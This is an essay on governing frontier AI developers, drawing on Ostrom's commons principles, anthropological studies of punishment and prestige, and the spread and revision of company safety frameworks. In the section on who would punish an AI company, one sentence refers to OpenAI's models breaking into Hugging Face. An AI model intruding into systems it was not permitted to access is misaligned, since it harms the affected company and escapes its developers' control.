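Boundaries matter because people will not invest in a resource that outsiders can ruin. In 1483 the villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, put in writing that buying land in the village gave a newcomer no right to graze cattle on the common pasture. Frontier developers cannot exclude newcomers this way, and a careless newcomer could hurt everyone, including the careful companies. The most practical boundary may be computing power. Garrido-Merchán cites work by Sastry and colleagues that describes computing power as easy to detect, measure and withhold. This boundary would cover everyone who trains a very large model but miss people who cheaply strip the safeguards from a published one.

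Developers write their own rules, but each developer's framework binds only itself, and it can rewrite that framework without its rivals' consent. It therefore gets no promise of caution from them in return for its own. Farmers in Valencia, by contrast, vote on rules that bind every farm on their canal. Developers who adopted joint rules would also have to share the costs. In the Spanish irrigation systems, the farmers who receive the most water pay the most towards guards and maintenance. Developers could similarly pay for shared safety testing in proportion to their revenue or computing power.

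Accountable monitoring is harder to apply to AI, despite the good evidence for it. In Valencia, the farmers who choose the syndic also go short when somebody steals water, so the monitor is accountable to the people harmed by theft. AI developers roughly correspond to the farmers, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. A monitor accountable only to developers might be lenient with them.

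Cox and colleagues write that monitors may need to answer to the people who most depend on the resource, which suggests a way to restate the principle. They compare two forests in Nepal. In one, the villagers hired and paid the guards and checked their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and too much timber was disappearing by the end of the study. If the general public depends most on AI safety, a monitor should answer to the public or its representatives, regardless of who pays the monitor.

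In some irrigation systems Ostrom studied, the farmer waiting for water makes sure the farmer before him doesn't exceed his turn. AI developers could monitor each other in a similar way if each had to let a rival test its new models before release. The rival would have a strong incentive to look for faults, but it might also exaggerate them, or go easy in the hope of similar treatment when its own model was tested. A neutral party would therefore need to hear the developer's side quickly.

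Disputes arise even over simple rules. Ostrom's example is a rule that each farmer must send one person for one day to help clean the canals. Farmers can disagree about whether a child counts, whether four hours is a day's work, and whether a farmer can clean the stretch beside his own field. If some families get away with sending children, others will stop sending their strongest workers. "Test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is at least as open to argument. A company might say that a modified version of an old model is not a new one, or that letting its own staff use a model is not a release. Valencia's court could hear a complaint within a week, with judges who understood irrigation. Developers have no equivalent, so they argue through public statements or wait for a regulator.

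Governments mostly accept the developers' right to make their own rules, and the California and New York laws build on the companies' safety frameworks. In Ostrom's account, local rules become fragile when officials insist that only the state may make them, because anyone who dislikes a rule can then ask the government to overturn it. An AI company with good political connections could try to get rid of a safety rule this way.

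### Several authorities at once

Valencia's farmers belong to a canal, each canal has a seat on the court, and the court exists within Spanish law. This is an example of what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority overlap and none runs everything. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary of her later work, complex resource systems can do well under such governance.

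One advantage of having several enforcers is that when one fails to act, another may. If a ditch-rider ignores a violation, the next farmer in line probably won't. If New York took no action against a company that ignored its own safety framework, the EU or a large customer might. Separate authorities can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

Separate authorities can each govern their own members well and still fail to protect a resource they share. Overgrazing was rare on the Swiss mountain pastures, but one situation where it occurred was when several villages used the same pasture without common rules, even though each village might have governed its own herders well. Governments face a similar problem with AI risk, because strict rules in one country do not protect it from an accident in another.

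### How an AI hazard differs from a fishery

AI safety is a public good, so among the problems Ostrom studied, it resembles the upkeep of irrigation canals much more closely than the sharing of fish or water. Irrigators have to build and maintain their canals together, and a farmer who stays at home on cleaning day can still expect his water to arrive. Ostrom compared this problem to supplying a public good. In the northern Philippines, irrigation associations required a day's work for every membership share in each work season, as well as materials. AI developers may have an advantage over irrigators, because safety does not need to be divided, and Ostrom thought that users who had not settled how to divide a resource might be unable to maintain it together.

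Monitoring is a bigger problem, because nobody can measure how much risk an AI company adds to the world. In Törbel, by contrast, each family could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it had fed through the winter. Cheating was difficult because herdsmen had to count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese.

Villagers could also learn from their mistakes. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the rules right in the first few attempts, and the youngest of the long-lived institutions she studied was more than a century old. A village that set its opening date too early could set a later one the following year. AI safety norms are only a few years old, and the worst mistakes might be permanent. For example, a company cannot take back a stolen model once someone has copied it.

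The most serious difference, however, is that most of the potential victims are outside the group. A group can govern itself well at other people's expense. Fishing companies that secretly agreed to keep prices high could have clear membership, joint rules, accountable monitors and a sensible scale of penalties, and still overcharge their customers.

The Philippine associations made their officials share the members' risks by paying them with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, where water ran short first. An official who wanted a good crop had to get water to everyone. It is difficult to make the head of an AI company share the risks its models create for others in the same way. Making companies pay for the harm their models cause would partly do this, but a company can lose no more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that.

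Ostrom and the political scientist Michael McGinnis replied to doubts about scale in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, arguing that many local and global problems are alike in substance and that the logic of the users' situation is basically the same despite the difference in size. They also argued that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. On this view, the principles describe how groups make and keep rules, and the subject of those rules matters little.

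Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, considered how Ostrom's principles apply to emerging technologies. He concluded that they carry over to a considerable extent, but that the list needs changes and additions for global resources and technological risks. He also thought Ostrom's approach would add self-governing bodies outside government to the available remedies of treaties, national regulation and market prices.

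The reply makes a convincing case that AI developers, like irrigators, need clear rules, monitors and a way to settle disputes. But it leaves open who should belong to the group. If only developers do, even an exact copy of Valencia's institutions would protect developers first. Representatives of the public would need to help write the rules and choose the monitors. Valencia's farmers never had to arrange this because they were the public most affected.

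### Penalties that rise by steps

In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom describes, guards on horseback patrolled the common land when it was closed. An occasional offender could settle the matter by giving the guard some cash or sake. The village also kept whatever the offender had cut, and he had to pay a fine to get back his tools and horse. Fines could be very large for serious offences or for people who refused to make amends. The harshest punishments were ostracism and banishment, which villages seldom used.

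The system left room for judgement. One guard found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables before the official opening day. They believed that the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their crops. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

Small first penalties keep people in the group. A farmer who usually obeys the rules but breaks them once in a desperate season is likely to resent a large fine and cooperate less afterwards. A small fine reminds him of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody is watching. Neighbours may also be more willing to report an offence when the penalty is mild.

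Communities that share AI resources seldom have such a scale. Garrido-Merchán rated how well they apply Ostrom's principles to data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. Graduated sanctions was the weakest principle, because most of these communities can penalize members only by excluding them. Hospitals that train a model together without pooling their patients' records, for example, can expel a member that sends in corrupted results but have no milder penalty. The ratings are one researcher's assessment, and Garrido-Merchán does not present them as measurements.

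Customers and business partners of a frontier developer can keep a contract or cancel it, and few will cancel over a late incident report. A better scale of penalties might begin with a private request for an explanation, followed by a public notice. After another breach, the company might have to pay for outside checks on its next model, and after that large customers might stop signing new contracts. Cutting a careless company off from warnings about hackers would be unwise at any step, because it would make the company's models easier to steal, which could harm everybody else.

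The drawback of graduated sanctions is that a company may still gain from its first breach. Suppose skipping a test is worth 10 to a company and others find out half the time. If the first penalty is 4, the company loses 2 on average and still gains 8. A third penalty of 40 would take away 20 on average, more than skipping the test is worth, but by then the company may have skipped several tests. A village can tolerate a few stolen poles, but a single untested AI model might do irreversible damage.

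Under Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, penalties can depend on how serious an offence is as well as how often someone has committed it. A developer that knowingly released a dangerous model could therefore face more than a private warning, even for a first offence. But no penalty can undo the damage, and penalties will not deter a company that expects to be too powerful to punish.

During a severe drought, the Japanese village of Shiwa could not risk even one person breaking open the dikes to take water. The temptation was so strong that the villagers did not trust even the guards, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. For the most dangerous AI models, the equivalent would be to have outsiders present before release, with the power to stop it. Graduated penalties could then deal with smaller, earlier lapses,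 such as a late report or a badly protected server, while there is still time to correct them.

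## How societies without courts or police punish rule-breakers

Valencia's farmers had paid guards, elected officials and a weekly court. AI developers share no such institutions, so societies that keep order without them may be a closer comparison. Anthropologists disagree about how these societies enforce their rules. Some think cooperation depends on third-party punishment, in which people punish violators who did not harm them. Others find that outsiders mostly stay out of a quarrel or help settle it, and leave any punishment to the victim.

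### Cowards on a Turkana cattle raid

The Turkana, a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya, sometimes raid their neighbours for cattle. Each warrior has roughly a 1% chance of dying on a raid. A man who hangs back is safer, and his people still benefit if the others win. To find out why men fight anyway, the anthropologist Sarah Mathew did nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she recruited nomadic herders visiting a market town because raids made the settlements around it too dangerous.

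*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) reports on 88 recent raids. The raiding parties numbered several hundred men, who were generally not relatives or daily companions. Some men deserted or acted like cowards, and their communities punished them, sometimes with a collective beating.

The size of the parties makes this surprising. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, imagine 300 people in a battle. If one hangs back, the chances of victory barely change, but anyone who punishes him bears the whole burden. Suppose that a man who punishes a coward loses the equivalent of one cow, and that the coward's better conduct on the next raid wins the party 30 more cows, which it divides equally. In a party of 20, the punisher's share is 1.5 cows, so punishing is worthwhile. In a party of 300, his share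 is a tenth of a cow, so every man would rather be a second-order free rider, someone who leaves the punishing to others.

The Turkana partly avoid this problem by settling in advance who should punish. A coward's age mates, the men born within a few years of him who herd, raid and attend gatherings together, may beat or fine him. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, tested what other people think of men who punish and men who don't. Turkana adults heard stories about a fictional warrior who sees another man's cowardice. In some versions he punishes the coward appropriately. In others he does nothing, punishes too harshly or punishes an innocent man. The listeners then said whether he had done wrong, and whether they would criticize him, punish him, or refuse him help or a marriage.

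Listeners disapproved more of a warrior who did nothing about a coward than of one who punished him appropriately, and they disapproved most of excessive or mistaken punishment. They were also more likely to object if one man punished the coward without consulting others, or if the punishers came from outside the group responsible for punishing him. When the coward hit back at his punishers, listeners condemned him more if he had deserved the punishment.

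Attitudes like these would give each man a reason to help punish rule-breakers. However, Mathew heard of no real case of the Turkana directly punishing someone for failing to punish. Mathew suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences may be enough because helping to punish is less of a burden than fighting. People may also judge an invented warrior more harshly than they would a friend.

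### Talk and ridicule among the Ju/'hoansi

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia still got most of their food by hunting and gathering in the 1970s. None of them has a duty to punish. For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), Wiessner took notes on 308 conversations in villages of 20 to 40 people, about half in 1974 and the rest in 1996 and 1997. Of these, 171 contained criticism and only 22 praise. About a fifth of the criticism took the form of jokes, mockery or pantomime. Most of the rest was open complaint, some of it harsh, and 2% of cases involved violence. The offender was usually present or within earshot.

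Complaints could hurt because people who complained harshly were unlikely to share food with the offender until they had calmed down. A respected leader, one of the few cattle owners in his village, listened in silence to a long series of complaints that he had not shared his meat. He then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away.

He was an exception. In 39% of cases the offender heard the criticism but did not visibly respond, and Wiessner estimates that only about a third of those complaints changed anyone's behaviour. Wiessner also examined 124 cases of group punishment in which the punishers were not simply regulating their own dealings with the offender. In 18, the offender visibly reformed or said they intended to, while in 11 the punishers suffered bad consequences, such as severed ties.

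Groups got a reaction more often than individuals did. When one person complained, there was no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% when three or more people joined in. This difference probably overstates the advantage of complaining as a group, because individuals mostly complained that relatives were neglecting them, and others hesitated to take sides in such matters.

The Ju/'hoansi had several ways to keep criticism from escalating. Women often took the lead where a man's criticism might start a fight. Everyone present took part in only 43 of 128 group punishments, and those who held back left the offender with enough friends to stay in the camp. The most respected person in the camp usually held back too. Anyone who criticized often or harshly became known as an "angry, sharp, or biting thing", though others were sometimes relieved that somebody had raised a tense subject.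 When a complaint plainly came from jealousy, listeners eventually told the complainer to be quiet.

In decades of fieldwork, Wiessner never saw anyone punish another person for failing to punish. The Ju/'hoansi therefore manage without the second-order punishment that the Turkana say they approve of, perhaps because joining in a complaint is much less demanding than beating an age mate.

They also spent little effort punishing ordinary free riders. Only 14% of the punishment concerned people who were persistently lazy, stingy or greedy. Such people had fewer chances to marry and fewer partners in the gift exchanges that gave families access to food elsewhere, because others chose somebody else rather than trying to reform them.

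A useful person could survive a lot of criticism. Villagers spent months trying to depose one ageing leader, partly because he secretly consumed tea and sugar. Whenever their opinion of him was about to reach a new low, he regained his influence by killing a large animal and sharing it, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. An AI company might similarly recover from a scandal by releasing an impressive new model.

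Wiessner thought these methods would not be enough in a larger society whose members moved around less. They were already failing among the Ju/'hoansi by the time the study appeared. Homicide increased greatly between 1993 and 2003 with the arrival of alcohol and other rapid changes, and offenders faced few consequences.

### Compensation among the Mentawai and the Enga

The Mentawai, who farm, forage and keep pigs on islands off Sumatra, provide the best evidence against third-party punishment. Interviews and observation there yielded details of 444 transgressions but no evidence that third parties punished anyone (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*).

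A Mentawai victim usually demands a payment called *tulou*. By custom it is worth twice what the offender took or destroyed, half as a replacement and half as a penalty. Among the 302 cases with reliable details, offenders paid in 249. In all of those, the victim, the victim's spouse or a close relative demanded the payment. When four offenders refused to pay, the victims or their immediate families seized the offenders' property. About one offence in six led to no payment.

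Outsiders were much more active as mediators. Half of the disputes involved a mediator, and about three-quarters of the mediators without a government post belonged to neither side's clan. In one case, a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, the only one in the area. About thirty people gathered while two local officials mediated. The owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and much else. The officials proposed dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows, and the owner's eldest son agreed because he wanted good relations with the other clan. The trapper's family gave up trees, gardens and pigs, and promised to buy a cow once they had saved enough.

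This evidence conflicts with the Turkana study less than it seems, because the offences differed. A thief wrongs an owner, who can be relied on to complain, while a coward lets down the whole raiding party. Nearly all the Mentawai offences were private wrongs such as theft and adultery, so they are little evidence of how the Mentawai would treat someone who endangered everyone. Interviews about past cases are also a poor way to find out whether people quietly avoided those who never paid.

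The Enga of Papua New Guinea have formal courts backed by police and prisons, but most prefer village courts, where local leaders hear cases in the open air. Wiessner, in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, analysed 333 village court cases from 2008 to 2019. The magistrates never called the police or recommended a jail sentence. They usually ordered compensation and left the community to make sure it was paid.

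Wiessner followed up 42 cases. In 27 of them the offender's side paid more than the court had ordered, and in 10 it paid less. Few offenders could have afforded the sums alone, and 39% of those who helped pay were distant relatives or not related at all. In this system, a good reputation works somewhat like insurance. People are generous to an offender who has been generous to them, but a repeat offender finds fewer and fewer helpers. In three cases nobody helped, because the offender was stingy or uncooperative, or had offended before.

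Villagers were willing to testify because they expected a settlement and had little reason to fear revenge. In 46% of the cases, however, somebody had already used violence before the dispute reached the court. Wiessner also accepts that compensation and reconciliation cannot remove dangerous people from a community, and that they are hard to organize on a large scale without formal leaders.

### The dispute over costly punishment

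In laboratory games, people often give up money to punish a cheat even when they can expect nothing in return. Some economists and anthropologists concluded that this willingness helps explain human cooperation in general. In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, Guala (2012) disagreed, accepting the laboratory results but finding no evidence that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. Outside the laboratory, Guala argued, people typically rely on institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the burden on those who punish, and give people reason to expect to deal with each other for longer.

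The design of the experiments supports some of this scepticism. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, note that most studies linking punishment to greater cooperation prevent the target from retaliating. A powerful supplier could retaliate against a small firm that criticizes it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that players in laboratory groups coordinated without discussion, leaving punishment to the strongest member even when that member lost by punishing.

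Henrich and Chudek (2012), in *Understanding the research program*, replied that Guala had misunderstood the work he criticized, and that the researchers behind it had long studied cooperation both with and without costly punishment. Garfield and colleagues later compared 131 societies and found evidence of physical punishment in 38%, material punishment such as fines in 35%, and execution in 34%. They cite these figures against Guala, but they counted any harm or loss imposed on a violator, including a victim seizing a thief's pig, regardless of who imposed it or whether it was costly to the punisher. Guala's claim was narrower, so the figures do not refute it.

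The Turkana raids are a more serious challenge, because the punishers belong to a large group and everyone benefits. But the age mates still consult one another and act together, which is close to what Guala says works. Critics also doubted that punishment explained the cooperation. Mathew and Boyd answered in *Reply to Baumard and Liénard* (2011) that anyone who credits reputation instead needs to explain why it would produce cooperation on the scale they observed.

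Wiessner found that some Ju/'hoansi punished rule-breakers without any direct reward, though they benefited from living in a harmonious camp. This field evidence gives little reason to expect a lone customer or employee to make serious personal sacrifices to challenge a powerful company.

### Reputation and stored wealth

Garfield and colleagues also asked which kinds of society use which punishments. They took one ethnography for each society and noted whether it mentioned damage to an offender's reputation, material penalties, physical punishment or execution. They expected to find more reputational punishment in larger and more unequal societies that stored food and traded with outsiders, because they thought a bad reputation would do more harm there.

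Trade fitted the prediction moderately well, but the relationships for inequality and food storage were the opposite of those predicted. With other factors held constant, the odds of finding reputational punishment were about a fifth as high in stratified societies as in egalitarian ones, and about a third as high in societies that stored food as in those that did not. The odds of finding material punishment were nearly five times as high in societies that stored food. These are central estimates with wide margins of error.

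The researchers think partner choice may explain the result. A hunter who cannot store meat will need a share of someone else's within days, so he suffers quickly if others stop sharing with him, whereas a farmer with a full granary can wait for their anger to pass.

If that is right, a bad reputation may do less harm to a company with large cash reserves than to one that depends on its next round of investment. The comparison is loose, because a company living off its reserves is still losing money. But it can hold out longer, and customers may give up a boycott before the company gives in. If the loss of business is shorter, others must be more likely to find out about the violation for the threat to deter the company, as in the earlier example of secretly skipped tests.

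A rich developer also has wealth that others can take. It could deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit some of the deposit if it broke a safety promise. This would be closer to the fines used in food-storing societies than to the ridicule used by foragers. Somebody would still have to decide whether the developer had broken its promise.

The data are too thin to support many further conclusions. Anthropologists easily miss gossip, and an author writing about a kingdom may describe its judges and executioners but leave out what the neighbours said. Longer books also mentioned more punishments of every kind.

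### Who would punish an AI company?

Large customers of AI developers could copy the Turkana practice of consulting before they punish. They could agree on what evidence of a broken safety promise they would accept and how each would respond, so that none had to act first and alone. They could also share the cost of an investigation. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes such a middle ground, in which third parties organize punishment to some degree without a publicly funded body to carry it out. Rival developers are less suited to coordinating punishment because antitrust law restricts what they may agree to and everybody would suspect their motives.

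Criticizing a company publicly is easier than cancelling a contract with it, and many people can join in. But Ju/'hoansi offenders often ignored criticism even from people they depended on for food. A company has even less reason to listen to critics who buy nothing from it and would never work for it, though criticism from researchers it hopes to hire is harder to ignore.

People who punish rule-breakers also need to avoid punishing the innocent. The Turkana disapproved more of punishing an innocent man than of letting a coward go unpunished. Similarly, a customer group that wrongly accused a developer of skipping its safety tests could quickly lose its authority. The group would have to hear the developer's side first, but the developer might release the model in the meantime.

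Mentawai and Enga justice depends on somebody with a grievance. Hugging Face was an obvious victim when OpenAI's models broke into it, and it could complain and ask for compensation. When a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, there is no such victim. The Turkana punish cowardice even when it harms no one in particular, but the punishers are men who go on raids themselves and could die because of the next coward. A contract could give a developer's customers a similar interest in whether tests are run. If the developer promised them that it would run certain tests, each customer would have grounds for complaint as soon as it learned that the developer had not.

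The comparison is weaker where it depends on family ties. An Enga offender's relatives help pay for what he did, and he knows they will help less next time if he doesn't reform. Shareholders also pay for a company's misconduct, but most of them have never met its executives and can sell their shares instead of arguing with them.

The heads of AI companies do not live among their critics either. Researchers come closest to sharing a daily life, since they change employers and meet former colleagues. The Turkana case suggests that a large group can punish rule-breakers even if most members are strangers, provided that each member belongs to a smaller circle whose opinion matters to him. A professional association could perhaps serve as that circle for AI researchers, but it would have less influence over them than age mates have over a warrior, because a researcher can resign.

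A Ju/'hoan who falls out with his camp may move away, and minor criticism seldom follows him, but he still needs people who will share food with him. The owner of an AI company can leave by selling it, and may never need the industry's goodwill again. A buyer who knows about misconduct will pay less, so reputation still matters to an owner who plans to sell. But if the owner skips tests this year, sells next year and nobody finds out until the year after, the owner keeps the gain and the buyer suffers the loss. Founders and executives would have more to fear from discovery if they had to keep their shares for several years after each major release.

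## Prestige as a source of cooperation, from hunters to AI companies

Prestige can change behaviour even when no one is willing to punish. If the most admired member of a group takes on a burden for everyone's benefit, others may do the same because they want to be like that member. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a careful AI company can influence its rivals this way, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropologists have studied something similar in societies whose leaders cannot force anyone to follow them.

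### Learning from the best hunter

A young hunter learns faster beside the best hunter in camp than alone, but every other learner wants the same place. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued that prestige grew out of this competition. Learners offer help, gifts and praise to an expert in return for his company. Beginners who cannot yet judge skill look to see whom other people listen to, so a person who has admirers tends to attract more.

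Learners also copy much more than the skill they want to learn, because they can't tell which of the expert's habits matter. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) imagine a girl watching a hunter who leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, prays before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might help, so she copies most of them.

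Villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji behaved somewhat like this. If they thought somebody was the best yam grower, they were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from that person. They were also two to three times as willing to learn about fishing and medicinal plants from them, even after researchers accounted for how much the villagers thought the person knew about those subjects.

Among the Andaman Islanders, each local group usually had one man with special influence, a skilled hunter and fighter who was also generous, kind and slow to anger. Younger men brought him presents, helped him cut canoes and joined his turtle hunts. Such influence exists even where people try hard to suppress it. In the Kalahari, the best hunters still lead the hunting parties, even though a hunter who has made several kills in a row takes time off to avoid envy and his companions insult the meat he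 brings home.

In Melanesia, a leader known as a Big Man holds no formal office. He wins followers through his gardening, speeches, magic and courage in war. He organizes their work and gives away what they produce, which puts other people in his debt and attracts more followers. His main following rarely exceeds 80 people. Henrich and colleagues suggest that he influences people beyond this group by other means, such as useful connections and, at the edges of his influence, threats.

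Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, measured how being watched by a Big Man affected cooperation among the Teop of Bougainville, in Papua New Guinea. Each player could keep 10 kina, the local currency, or give it up so that an anonymous partner received 20. With no observer, 47% gave. When a Big Man from the player's own village watched, 64% did. When the Big Man came from a different language group, 41% gave, although the difference between the two Big Man conditions was not statistically significant.

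Players who saw the Big Man often were more likely to give, but whether they accepted his guidance in daily life made no difference. In another version, players who could fine each other gave nearly as often as those watched by a local Big Man, but the fines left them poorer than players who had neither fines nor an observer. The experiment measured people's wish to look good rather than imitation, but it suggests that admired people have the most influence over those who expect to meet them again.

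### When a leader's example spreads

Henrich and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether imitation alone could make people more cooperative, so they left out punishment, reputation and repeated dealings. In the model, people join random teams of *n*, each with one leader, for a task such as a turtle hunt. Anyone who helps gives up *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which the whole team shares equally. The helper gets *b*/*n* back, so the net loss from helping is *C* = *c* − *b*/*n*.

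The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader with probability *p*, and otherwise does what he learned as a child. The next generation learns from this one, and prefers to copy people who did well. In large teams, helping spreads when

*bp*² > *C*.

The term *p*² is the probability that any two followers have both copied the leader. It matters because copying concentrates helpers in the same teams. Suppose that *c* is 1, *b* is 5, *p* is 0.5 and half of the population learned to help as children. If the leader helps, half of the followers copy the leader and half of the rest help anyway, so 75% help, compared with 25% if the leader doesn't help.

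| | Share who help | Helper's payoff | Free rider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader helps | 75% | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Leader does not help | 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average across all teams | 50% | 2.125 | 1.875 |

Free riders earn more than helpers within every team. But three-quarters of the helpers are on teams whose leader helps, while three-quarters of the free riders are on the poorer teams. Helpers therefore earn more on average, and the next generation copies them. If *b* were only 3, free riders would earn more on average. With *p* at 0.5, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost.

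Followers may not keep the habits they copy. If a copied habit lasts with probability *s*, Henrich and colleagues replace *p*² with *sp*². When *p* is 0.7 and every copied habit lasts, the benefit must be about twice the cost. When only half last, *sp*² is 0.245 and the benefit must again be about four times the cost.

If *s* is zero, followers merely defer to the leader. They help while he is leading them, then return to their old habits and pass those on. People with helpful habits are therefore no longer more likely than anyone else to be in a helpful team, and helping more often only leaves them worse off. The leader is an exception, because his habits affect how his team behaves, but he is only one person in a team of 100. In this model, mere deference therefore cannot spread cooperation in large groups, whether the followers act from politeness or fear.

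An experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe gives some support to the idea that prestige encourages both leading and copying. After a trivia contest, the organizers gave gold stars, ribbons and applause to players they had chosen arbitrarily, though the players thought the awards were for good answers. Pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Players without stars copied a starred first mover 45% of the time, while starred players copied an unstarred one 30% of the time. Starred players cooperated 55% of the time when they moved first and only 13% when they moved second. Pairs in which the starred player moved first earned 80% more than the others.

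The model applies less easily to AI companies than the experiment might suggest. In the model, cooperation spreads because there are many teams and the cooperative ones prosper. The leading AI companies are more like a single team, since a catastrophe caused by one could harm them all. Within a team, free riders always earn more than cooperators. A careful AI company would therefore need some private reward for its caution before its rivals had a financial reason to imitate it.

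### Prestige as payment for public service

Price and Van Vugt (2014) propose in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* that followers often use prestige to reward leaders for serving the whole group. A war leader who fights in the front line may win territory for everyone, and his followers reward him with favours, gifts and obedience. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, by contrast, a learner defers to an expert in return for private lessons, and a learner who shows no respect may not be taught.

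Followers who show a war leader no respect still share in his victory, so each follower can leave it to the others to reward him. If too many do, the leader has little reason to keep taking risks. Price and Van Vugt therefore predict that followers will punish or exclude anyone who benefits from a good leader without showing respect. They acknowledge that many evolutionary researchers doubt that direct reciprocity can explain cooperation in groups.

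A careful AI company faces a similar problem. It is rewarded for publishing a safety technique only if particular researchers or customers choose to join it or buy its products. A researcher who admires the company may still take a higher salary elsewhere and hope that others will reward the company.

Leaders also have less need to serve people who cannot leave. Nomadic hunter-gatherers can walk away from a bully, but on the Pacific Northwest Coast, villages of 500 to 800 people depended on salmon runs that their chiefs controlled. Slaves made up 7% to 15% of a typical community there. An AI company whose customers had no good alternative could likewise stop caring whether they admired it.

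The best long-term evidence on status and cooperation comes from the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues followed the men of one village for eight years in *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (2019). The men named those who had shared food with them or helped them with work, and some of them ranked photographs of the others by respect and influence. Men of higher status gained more cooperation partners, and men whose partners had high status tended to rise in status.

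These effects were small. Each additional point of a man's status raised the odds that another man would name him as a partner by 6%, whereas kinship raised them by 81%. The odds that a man would name another were more than four times as high if the other had named him earlier. High status also did not reinforce itself. If the same holds among AI companies, admiration will affect whom they work with, but established relationships will matter much more.

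### How the first safety framework spread

In Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the private reward for caution comes largely from recruiting. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

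This could partly overcome the free-rider problem, because a company that ignores the practice loses people it wanted to hire. But Amodei offers his own experience as evidence and gives no figures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), likes the approach but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

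A company can gain on average by leading even if it isn't certain that others will follow. In the earlier example, two cautious companies got 2 each, a lone cautious one got −1, and two careless ones got 0. Suppose the rival will copy a cautious leader with probability *p* and otherwise cut corners. Leading brings 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than 0 when *p* is above one-third. If customers are ready to leave a cautious company, being cautious alone brings −3, so *p* has to be above 0.6.

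Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had agreed to.

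In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul still had none.

Anthropic (2026) regards the spread of frameworks as a success for its policy. It adds that some companies have also copied its practice of using classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, yet the results did not settle whether the models were dangerous. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

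### Promises that depend on rivals

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first framework, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The framework also left room for Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe.

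The second version broadened the clause. According to Williams and Freund, it applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

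In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The third version of its safety policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by foreign governments to the recommendations.

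Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep.

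A clause that makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do is a written form of direct reciprocity. It limits what a careful company can lose to a careless one, and rivals can see from it that they won't be alone in cutting corners for long. Among several companies, however, it can lower everyone's safeguards to the level of the least careful. If ten developers keep a norm and an eleventh breaks it, all ten may have grounds to loosen their own safeguards.

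Mistakes could have the same effect. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has lowered its safeguards. There is then a 23% chance each year that at least one company loosens its own safeguards by mistake, and that could give the other four a real reason to loosen theirs.

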